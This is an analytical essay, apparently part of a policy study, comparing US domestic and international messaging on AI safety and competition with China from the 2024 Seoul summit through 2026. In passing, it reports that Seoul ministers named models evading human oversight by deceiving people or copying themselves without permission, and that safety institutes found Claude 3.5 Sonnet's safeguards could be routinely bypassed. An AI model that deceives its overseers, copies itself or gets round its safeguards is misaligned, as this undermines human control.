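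Ministers met the next day, and this time China was there. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists it among the main participants. But MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China did not join the ministers' agreement, which 27 countries and the European Union endorsed. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, did not endorse it either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The ministers did not use the phrase about democratic values, so it can't explain why China did not join.

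The ministerial statement is more specific about danger than the leaders' text or anything at Bletchley. In the copy published by the Australian government, ministers describe two kinds of severe risk. A model might give non-state groups meaningful help in making chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the French summit. They also said that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risks," nearly the same phrase Harris had used in London.

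The 27 countries at Seoul recognized a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own jurisdictions. Most of them had no frontier developer, so this required nothing of them, but the United States had several of the most important ones. A foreign government assessing whether Washington meant what it endorsed would do well to start by checking whether an American agency examines American models, since that question has a yes-or-no answer.

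The leaders attached a third text to their declaration, the Seoul Statement of Intent, which deals with linking the safety institutes. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and said their steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. Six months earlier at Bletchley, governments including China's had wanted an "internationally inclusive" research network. China had no part in the network that some of those governments set out to build at Seoul.

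The United States took the initiative on the network. As the summit began, Raimondo announced plans for it and for a meeting in the San Francisco area, where the American institute had recently set up a presence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* presents both alongside a strategy for the institute. The government did not let the idea lapse after May, which suggests that it saw the summits as more than theater.

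### What the network did in San Francisco

On November 20 and 21, 2024, the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American institute served as chair. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership matched the Seoul leaders' group, except that Kenya joined and Germany and Italy, which the European Union also represents, had no separate seats.

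By then, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led the network's first joint test, which NIST describes in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024). They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, for its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up instead of relying on material it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

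This matters for the thresholds that ministers had discussed at Seoul. If the same model scores as dangerous in London and harmless in Singapore because the testers worded a question differently, governments can't agree on when it has crossed a threshold. Governments learned almost nothing from the exercise about whether Llama could help someone build a weapon, and none had to reveal a secret.

Meanwhile, the American and British institutes had done work closer to Bletchley's purpose. Earlier that week, TIME reported, they shared preliminary findings from pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its biological and cyber abilities and found that people could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Within a year of the London announcement, the American institute was testing a frontier model with a foreign partner. It needed Anthropic's cooperation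 because it relied on voluntary testing.

Governments and foundations committed a modest sum, just over $11 million, to research on the risks of synthetic content (images, sound and text made with AI), such as fraud and child sexual abuse material. The United States designated $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, USAID, the Knight Foundation committed $3 million, and the AI Safety Fund and the Omidyar Network added $1.25 million between them. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia the equivalent of $1.42 million a year. Counting one year from each of those two countries, the total is $11.27 million, of which the American government supplied about a third. That share overstates its contribution to the research, because USAID's money was also for wider work on AI in the countries it assisted.

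None of this money was for testing frontier models for catastrophic risks. It still addressed a real problem, since synthetic content was already hurting people and Harris had insisted that such harms count. But a government could fund all of it without giving up anything in a contest with China.

The American hosts brought up that contest at the meeting. They announced a task force, led by the American institute, in which several departments would test advanced models for dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons. NIST said the task force would help "maintain American leadership in AI development" and keep adversaries from misusing American technology. In a recorded message, Senator Chuck Schumer said that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road."

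Raimondo replied to race language more directly than any other senior American official at these events. She said that advancing AI was right, but that going "as quickly as possible, just because we can," without thinking about the consequences, wasn't smart. She also told delegates that safety breeds trust and that trust speeds adoption. Biden's national security adviser had made almost the same argument to American officers a month earlier.

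### Leadership and safety in the October 2024 memorandum

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on October 24. He addressed it to his own cabinet and agencies, so it is a good place to look for a domestic message that differs from the one at the summits. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented it the same day at the National Defense University in Washington. Officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024) that they wanted him to speak directly to rising military and intelligence professionals.

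Biden's memorandum used openly competitive language, stating that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and that a government that moves too slowly "risks losing ground to strategic competitors." Biden told agencies to streamline visas for people working on sensitive technologies and permits for AI infrastructure, and to protect AI companies from foreign spies. *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (Castro, 2024) presents the memorandum as proof that the administration took the threat of losing the "global AI race" seriously.

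The same document gave the safety institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would check whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy were to develop classified tests. The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, including "guidance on engaging with competitors."

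In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan denied that the two aims conflict. He said safety standards let the early railroads run faster because people trusted the trains. He said AI would be similar, since "uncertainty breeds caution" and commanders are slow to adopt a system they don't trust.

This argument is good for using AI but weaker for building it. An officer who has seen a system pass a test may well deploy it sooner, but a test that finds a problem doesn't help a company release a finished model faster when a rival is a few weeks behind. The administration avoided this conflict between testing and speed by leaving the testing voluntary. The institute could recommend that a developer fix a dangerous model, but the memorandum gave it no power to stop the release.

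Biden required minimum safeguards for the government's own riskiest uses of AI, but he also told agencies to set up waivers that would "balance" those safeguards against the need to use AI in critical missions. Agencies would therefore weigh safety against speed case by case, in decisions that foreign governments might never see. Those governments also could not read the memorandum's classified annex, which covers, among other things, countering adversaries' use of AI.

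Sullivan also had a different race in mind from the commission's. He wanted the military and intelligence agencies to deploy AI faster than America's rivals did, and warned that America could have the best team and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field." He took no position on whether AGI was close, telling the officers that some experts expected exponential progress within the decade, that others expected a plateau, and that the government had to be ready for either.

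Sullivan then told this military audience about the administration's work abroad, citing Bletchley and Seoul, a United Nations resolution on AI that China had co-sponsored, and a meeting on AI risk between American and Chinese officials in Geneva that May. He said the United States should always be willing to talk with China about AI, then immediately condemned China's use of it for repression.

Biden's officials who dealt with foreign governments largely said roughly the same things at home as abroad, as we would expect if the mixed American message came from different speakers with different powers. Harris emphasized leadership in Washington and shared risk in London, so anyone who heard only the London speech would have underestimated how competitive the administration was. But Raimondo spoke of competition at Bletchley, and Sullivan defended dialogue with China to military officers who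 might one day have to fight it. Leading in AI and reducing its risks conflict only when a safety measure would make the United States lose its lead, and none of the measures these officials announced did so.

The administration left office before it had to make that choice. Every task in the memorandum with a deadline of 90 days or more was due after Biden's term ended on January 20, 2025. The diplomatic strategy was due on February 21 and the tests of two models by April 22. Sullivan asked Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements, as one would expect if the administration meant to carry them out, but the next president would decide whether to continue.

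### Six days in November 2024

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. The network of safety institutes met on November 20 and 21.

| Date | Speaker and place | Main audience | What the speaker could do | Message |
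|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 16 | President Biden, with Xi, in Lima | The Chinese government | Direct the executive branch until January 20 | Keep people in control of nuclear decisions |
| November 19 | The commission, in Washington | Congress | Recommend | Fund a race to AGI |
| November 20–21 | Commerce and State Departments, in San Francisco | Partner governments, companies and researchers | Run programs with the money and powers they already had | Test models together and don't rush |
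| November 20 | Senator Schumer, by recording, in San Francisco | The same people | Introduce bills and vote on them | Don't let China write the rules |

Raimondo's warning against going as fast as possible directly contradicts the commission's call for a race. The schedules suggest that the two statements came in the same week by coincidence, not because Washington was deliberately offering reassurance while preparing a crash program. Raimondo had announced the San Francisco meeting in May, and the two departments published its dates beforehand in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The commission reports every year.

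A foreign government could learn very little about Biden from the commission's report, because he didn't appoint the commissioners or approve their text. They would probably have written the same thing whether or not he was sincere in Lima. An observer who judged Biden less sincere when the report came out on November 19 misunderstood how the American government works.

The report was more informative about Congress. Members of both parties backed the report, and Schumer, a Democrat who supported AI regulation, talked about China at a meeting on safety. A foreign official could reasonably conclude that Congress would more readily fund competition with China than model testing with Singapore, but not that it would fund a race to AGI, which it did not do.

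By comparing Lima with San Francisco, Chinese officials could also see that the president was willing to deal with them directly on nuclear weapons, the one area where an accident might kill people in both countries within an hour. For the routine work of testing models, the United States had formed a group that didn't include them. The same division had appeared on the second day at Bletchley. On the Wednesday that the group first met, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model that, according to TIME, was thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's. The group's members were going to develop common tests without China, the country most likely to build the next models that needed testing.

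For anyone planning beyond January, Biden's sincerity mattered less than the election. Trump had won on November 5, and when Biden met Xi he had 65 days left in office. If a foreign government was 90 percent sure that Biden and his officials meant what they said that week, and gave even odds that his successor would continue a sincere policy, it should have put the chance of a sincere American policy lasting into the spring at 45 percent. The next summit, in Paris three weeks after the inauguration, gave Trump's officials an early chance to show whether they would continue the policy.

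## Vance's speech and the unsigned declaration in Paris

On February 11, 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes to world leaders and technology executives. That day some 60 governments and regional bodies endorsed a declaration on AI, but the United States didn't. Vance never mentioned the declaration, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), though many news reports ran the two events together as if his speech explained why the United States wouldn't sign. The speech is good evidence of what the new administration wanted from other countries, but the missing signature is harder to interpret because the administration gave no official reason for it at the time.

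### What Vance told the summit

Vance opened with a joke about coming for the free wine. He said he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago." He thought conferences on new technologies were often "too risk averse" and that AI called for the opposite attitude.

Vance made four promises. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard," and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. The administration would encourage growth, because excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. American AI would stay free from ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. The government would make AI a source of jobs, and he assured the audience that AI would never replace human beings.

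Vance complained that Europe's Digital Services Act burdened American companies with "massive" rules on removing content and policing misinformation, and that the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, imposed heavy legal costs on small firms. Neither law is about frontier models that could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. Vance didn't mention the European Union's AI Act, which does deal with such models. He invited other countries to copy the American approach "if it makes sense for your nations," but said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

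Vance also made an argument against safety rules that doesn't depend on China. He said the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already lead the market, so politicians should ask whether a proposed safety rule would benefit the public or the company. His suspicion is fair, since OpenAI can afford a license more easily than a startup can. But it should also apply when a big company asks for fewer rules, as OpenAI did a month later.

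Vance's harshest words were for "authoritarian regimes." He accused some of them of stealing AI and using it for spying and propaganda, and promised to stop adversaries from acquiring AI that could threaten everyone. He warned other governments against buying from such regimes, citing cheap, subsidized cameras and 5G equipment, and said a country that accepted the bargain was chaining itself to "an authoritarian master." He never named China, but nearly all his listeners must have recognized the reference to Huawei.

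Vance used the word "safety" five times, four of them dismissively or suspiciously. In the best-known line, he said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. The fifth use came at the end, where he compared AI to weapons like the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he had held the day before. Such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. Choosing opportunity didn't mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window," he said, "but focus matters."

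That sentence deserves limited weight, because Vance named no danger that governments should tackle together and didn't mention the American institute that tests AI models. But it left him room to support testing later, as the administration did in July. That support would have been awkward if he had said safety was worthless.

### Who the speech was for

Vance's most obvious audience was European regulators. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes the speech as a rebuke to them and part of a "widening three-way rift" over AI. French President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But Vance noticed that the Europeans were changing their minds, and said he was glad to see a "deregulatory flavor"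 in the summit's conversations. At the summit, European leaders and companies announced about €200 billion in planned AI investment.

Vance urged governments that were choosing an AI supplier to buy American and to distrust the cheaper alternative. Although he used the word "partner", these governments would mostly be customers, because he also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips.

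Officials in Beijing heard that Washington would guard its chips and try to turn other countries against Chinese suppliers. Vance offered them nothing in return and mentioned no danger that the two countries might share. DW (2025) reports that he left before Macron's closing address, and China endorsed the declaration that day.

Other passages make sense only for listeners at home. Vance mocked American image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man and First World War soldiers as women. He promised American workers a "seat at the table" and praised the administration's immigration policy, which foreign ministers had no particular reason to care about. At home, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech the same day in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce,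 called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Some of the speech's bluntness may have had little to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times says Vance was trying to project Trump's "forceful new style of diplomacy" both in Paris and at a security conference in Munich later that week.

### The same lines in Washington

Nineteen days before the speech, Trump signed an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." He told agencies to identify anything they had done under Biden's revoked order that obstructed this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind it. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

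The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, with "Winning the Race" above the title. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Wikiwand's *AI Action Plan* reports that the plan proposed more than 90 actions and that Trump signed three further orders at the launch in Washington. Rubio's signature means that the message to Americans about winning a race came partly from an official who conducted foreign policy.

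| Subject | Trump's order, January 23 | Vance in Paris, February 11 | Action plan, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's position | "global AI dominance" | "the leader in AI" | "global dominance" |
| A race | Not mentioned | The future will be "won," but no "race" | In the title and the introduction's first sentence |
| China | Not named | Not named, but "authoritarian regimes" | Named, with a section on countering its influence |
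| Other countries | Not mentioned | "America wants to partner with all of you" | "America's AI alliance" |
| American AI abroad | Not mentioned | "the gold standard, worldwide" | "the gold standard for AI worldwide" |
| Rules | "barriers to American AI innovation" | "excessive regulation" | "onerous regulation" |
| Bias | "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" | "free from ideological bias" | "free from ideological bias" |
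| Workers | Not mentioned | At the center of AI policy | "central" to AI policy |
| Dangers of AI | Not mentioned | Safety still matters, but "focus matters" | Tests for national security risks and research on controlling AI |

The wording is closest on ideological bias, where it barely changes. In the January order, the word "safe" appears only in the title of the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The July plan also quotes Vance's speech in support of deregulation, with a small change. Vance had said that restricting AI's development now would paralyze the technology. The officials wrote that restricting it "with onerous regulation" would do so, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend. Trump used the same verb in December, writing in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that his predecessor had tried to "paralyze" the industry.

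Vance's wording differs most from the other two on dominance. In Paris he said that America was the leader and intended to remain so, but he never said that it sought to dominate anyone. He was talking to potential customers, and the stronger word would have given them a reason to buy elsewhere. In the Center for a New American Security's annotated copy of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri warns of "a tension between publicly calling for 'dominance'" and wanting allies to build on American technology. He writes that those allies already worry about depending on American cloud companies and have seen Washington use its economic power against them in trade.

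### The plan's international chapter

The July plan assigned federal agencies to act on Vance's sales pitch. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" export packages of chips, models, software and applications. Other agencies, including the State Department and the Export-Import Bank, would help arrange the deals. Chilukuri notes that Huawei won many 5G contracts by offering the same kind of bundle, with financing and support included.

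The plan is tougher on countries that don't cooperate than anything Vance said in Paris. The officials recommend using tools such as "secondary tariffs" to make an ally comply if it sells adversaries technology the United States is withholding. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS replied that allies already know about such threats and that inducements such as faster licensing would help more.

The chapter also criticizes the international bodies that have tried to govern AI, including the United Nations and the G7. The officials say that many of these efforts have produced burdensome regulations and vague "codes of conduct," or have let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition. They want American diplomats in these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence." They don't mention the AI summits, and they propose no talks with China on any subject.

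Michael Depp, also of CNAS, thought this was less new than it sounded. The United States had long been skeptical of letting the United Nations write enforceable rules for AI, and it had proposed vague codes of its own, including the declaration on military AI that Kamala Harris promoted in London in 2023. The complaint about vagueness is therefore a little unfair. Biden's officials were warmer about international agreements than Trump's, but they weren't offering to be bound by them.

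The speech and the plan differ most on the dangers of AI. In the July plan, officials warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological and nuclear weapons. They assigned the job of testing these systems, in partnership with developers, to CAISI, the renamed American safety institute. Caleb Withers of CNAS recalls that it had been unclear whether the institute would survive the change of president.

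The officials also admitted in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." They proposed a research program on interpreting and controlling these systems, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency. On biology, they proposed a binding rule that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen their orders and customers. The government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." They considered it essential to work with allies so that other countries adopted the screening too.

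These measures are consistent with treating AI as a race. The officials wanted AI they could control because unpredictable systems are hard to use in war. Jake Sullivan had made a similar argument under Biden. They also expected tests of American models to reveal what adversaries would soon be able to do. But the measures make the Paris speech look like an incomplete account of American policy, since Vance dismissed the dangers of AI there and his colleagues included a modest program for dealing with them in a domestic plan five months later.

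### What the declaration asked for

The declaration that the United States did not sign is broad and rather mild, and it required no government to change a law or restrain a company. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full text, whose title calls for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories set out six priorities: access to AI for poorer countries, trustworthy AI, innovation without too much market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. They welcomed a new platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed plans for a United Nations dialogue and scientific panel on AI.

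The declaration covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The governments say that enjoying AI's benefits depends on "Trust and Safety," and they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They also promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They don't mention frontier AI, biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control or the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

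The Canadian copy of the declaration lists 60 signatories (58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission), one fewer than the 61 that CSIS counts. They include China, India, Germany and Japan, as well as eight of the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes. The two founding members not listed are the United States and Britain.

Headlines about an Anglo-American refusal left out other countries that had not signed. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but none of them is on the Canadian list. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says that multiple other countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign by the end of the day.

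The United States probably decided not to sign before Vance spoke. The week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated January 30 and reported that American officials looked unlikely to sign. The wording was nearly final by February 7, when officials in Brussels sent the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to member states for adoption. Worldcrunch notes that diplomats usually negotiate such texts over several weeks. Trump's administration was ten days old on the date of the leaked draft, so it had little time to reshape a document that others had started.

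### Why Washington and London didn't sign

The accounts of why the United States didn't sign are all secondhand. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that the United States gave no immediate explanation, and that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said he wasn't aware of one. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times report, cites an official from a country that signed. The official, who had been present for the talks, said the language on multilateralism put the Americans off.

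Other accounts pointed to the declaration's wording. Politico's sources, cited in heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, said the Americans objected to calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. A Times of London report, copied on Storyfa, says they had pushed to remove such language. RUSI, citing The Times, gives a longer list of objections, saying the Americans wanted no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations.

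These accounts are compatible, and they fit the January order. An administration that had just denounced "engineered social agendas" was unlikely to endorse a text about inclusion, gender equality and the planet. The University of Oxford's expert comment *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggests that some people might see the call for inclusive AI as the "ideological bias" that Vance was attacking. In PYMNTS, a source close to the organizers said the refusal was expected because Washington resists stringent regulation. This explanation is weaker because, although Washington may resist such regulation, the declaration contains none.

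Britain gave official reasons for not signing and repeated them for months. Baroness Twycross, a minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (Twycross, 2025). Lord Vallance had said the same in a written answer in February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Twycross added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so sustainability can't have been the obstacle for Britain that it apparently was for the Americans.

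Britain's unofficial explanations were less consistent. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive," which is nearly the opposite of too vague. A government source quoted by PYMNTS mentioned specific language that Britain had been unable to amend. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

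Many people suspected that Britain was trying to please Trump, who had just decided to impose tariffs on imported steel. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, a spokesman for the prime minister denies it, saying, "This isn't about the US." UKAI, a British trade body for AI companies, welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. None of this proves the suspicion, but the official reason would be more convincing if Britain had said which sentence on security it wanted to add.

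### Whether the refusal was a vote against safety

Many readers probably remember the Paris summit for the refusal to sign, which was the headline of Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* also reported that Vance had called the declaration a "massive" set of regulations amounting to "authoritarian censorship," but in the transcript he used "massive" to describe the rules under Europe's Digital Services Act and "authoritarian censorship" in a promise about American AI.

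People who worried most about AI's dangers didn't like the declaration either. Experts told Transformer that the leaked draft was a "wasted opportunity" and barely mentioned risks. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity." According to RUSI, the safety community came to Paris expecting the other governments to respect the work begun at Bletchley, and left disappointed. A government that cared only about catastrophic risk could have refused to sign the declaration in protest.

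The United States gave no sign of doing that. The British at least said publicly that they wanted more on national security, while the Americans never said what safety text they would endorse. If The Times is right that they wanted existential risk left out, they got what they wanted and still refused to sign, so safety language can't have been their final reason for refusing. Their request would still count against them, because it suggests that they were trying to weaken an already weak text.

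The reason for the refusal determines how much it reveals about the American government's willingness to accept limits on its AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 40 percent chance that the government would accept such limits to reduce shared dangers. If the declaration had been a serious text about those dangers, a willing government might refuse it 30 percent of the time and an unwilling one 80 percent. The refusal would then lower the observer's estimate to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.48), or 20 percent. But if the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" would have led either kind of government to refuse 80 percent of the time, the estimate should stay at 40 percent. The Paris text was much closer to the second case. Vance's remark about hand-wringing is better evidence of indifference to safety than the missing signature.

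### How far the messages converged

By the summer of 2025, American messages at home and abroad had arguably converged on racing. Within six months, the president, the vice president and three senior advisers had made much the same case, partly in the same phrases, and the advisers quoted the Paris speech to Americans as a statement of policy. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that the speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, which favored the July plan, concluded that beating China was the administration's top priority.

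Before 2025, the starkest race language came from outside the executive branch, and Biden's officials mostly said the same thing at home and at the summits. The gap between domestic rhetoric and summit diplomacy closed mainly because Trump agreed with people Biden had partly resisted. This change does not show that the United States had hidden its real position at Bletchley.

The converged message also focused less on AGI than the commission's had. Vance didn't mention AGI or superintelligence. According to the July plan's introduction, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. This is a race for customers, much like the one Brad Smith of Microsoft had described to the Senate. It leaves more room for an agreement about a shared danger than a race for permanent military superiority would, because a method for detecting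 bioweapon risks costs neither side many sales.

Even so, foreign governments could learn more from Vance than from the earlier mixture of messages. Insincere speakers would happily warn about shared risk at a safety summit and promise senators that America will beat China, because summit attendees and many senators welcome those messages. Vance told his hosts something they didn't want to hear, and the administration passed up some easy goodwill in Paris by not signing a declaration that committed the country to almost nothing.

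Vance may have been trying to please people at home. A quarrel with European regulators is popular with American technology companies and many Republican voters, and a summit is a good place for one. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, the audience at home may have subverted the message to the audience abroad by making Vance sound more hostile to cooperation than the administration was. The best check is to look at passages that nobody writes for applause. Deep in the July plan, the officials who promised victory also set out export packages and tariff threats, which suggests that they were serious about the commercial part of the race. They also asked for DNA screening and tests of frontier models, which suggests that Vance's closing remark about safety wasn't entirely for show.

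Foreign governments therefore had a fairly clear idea that Washington would ask them to buy American, regulate lightly and avoid Chinese suppliers. They had learned much less about what Washington might agree to with China. Neither Vance nor the officials who signed the plan addressed whether the United States would accept a limit on its own AI if Beijing accepted the same one.

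## Rejecting global rules while negotiating with Beijing

In 2026, American officials rejected international rules for AI at multilateral meetings, but in bilateral talks with Beijing they agreed to discuss the technology's dangers and to set up a way for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. Vance had offered China nothing like that in Paris the year before.

### What Kratsios told governments in New Delhi

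Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, went with him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In 2024, when he could not yet speak for the country, Helberg sat on the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

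In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracies and centralized control would spoil the technology's promise and that each country should make rules to suit its own people. He said policies built around safety and "speculative risks" protect the companies that already lead and shut developing countries out. He complained that forums such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintain "a general atmosphere of fear." He worried that the world could abandon AI out of fear, as he believed it had abandoned nuclear power for decades.

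Kratsios used race language too, calling the administration's 2025 action plan "a strategy for winning the AI race." He hinted that rival countries that claim breakthroughs have copied American work, but he didn't name China, which endorsed the summit's declaration along with the United States.

Kratsios spent much of the speech selling American AI to foreign governments. He offered them American data centers ("They build it; it's yours"), loans from several American agencies to pay for them, and Peace Corps volunteers to help run AI in public services. A new program would include other countries' leading AI companies in the export packages, so that those countries could buy American without giving up their own industry. He reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed a Biden rule on AI exports that put India in "a supposed second tier."

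Kratsios did support some rules. He said a country needs "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" to earn the public's trust, and he favored separate rules for each industry. He was explaining how to get Americans to adopt AI, so the remark is about domestic law. Brookings treated it, together with the American endorsement of the declaration, as a possible sign that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation, but the endorsement is the better evidence.

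### Why the New Delhi text was easier to sign than the Paris one

The governments in New Delhi mostly wanted to spread AI rather than restrain it. They wrote that its "wide-scale adoption" had unprecedented potential for economic and social development. They called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust, and Kratsios talks about safety the same way. They also stated openly that the text was voluntary.

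In Paris, by contrast, the administration was new and faced a nearly finished text whose wording it reportedly disliked. By February 2026 it had been in power for a year and had an export program to promote. Refusing to sign would have embarrassed the host while the American delegation was there promoting that program.

The endorsement still fits a little awkwardly with the speech, in which Kratsios had urged governments not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination." A voluntary declaration does not sacrifice self-determination, but it is close to purely symbolic. In practice, the administration seems to object much less to symbolism than to an international body with authority over American companies.

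The same administration refused one mild text in Paris and endorsed another in New Delhi, while its message about safety hardly changed. Kratsios praised Vance for turning the conversation "from safety to opportunity" and continued in the same vein. This suggests that the wording and circumstances in Paris had a lot to do with the refusal. The signature in New Delhi is also poor evidence of a new interest in shared risks, because a government with no such interest could have signed just as readily.

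The lowest count of endorsers is 88. The highest comes from Brookings, which wrote in March that the United States "joined 91 countries and international organizations," leaving it unclear whether the United States was one of the 91 or the 92nd. The counts may differ because of late endorsements and because sources treat the organizations differently. Brookings lists all the G7 countries, China and the EU among the endorsers, so the disagreement doesn't affect the members that matter most here.

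### The Paris Call

France tried again on November 9, 2026, with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have AI models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

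Only six countries were on the list, so not signing was the normal choice and doesn't suggest any special American hostility. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a speech in New York about American relations with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expects the two countries to share methods for testing AI and to have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The administration was arranging with its main rival roughly what France and Canada had just promised each other, so it can't have objected to testing or alerts as such.

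The administration will apparently sign joint statements on AI with partners it chooses, or nonbinding ones with nearly every country. 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) describes a November 16 exchange in which a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The ministry's spokesperson answered that countries shouldn't form closed and exclusive circles.

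### Five meetings with China

American and Chinese leaders or officials have dealt with AI at five main meetings since 2024, two of them under Biden.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | How the two accounts compare | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | An exchange of views | Separate accounts, each with its own complaint | Any next step |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | They match | What counts as control |
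| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Bessent announced plans for a safety protocol | The White House left it off its list of results | What the protocol would contain |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | They match, except on what to call AI | What counts as an incident |
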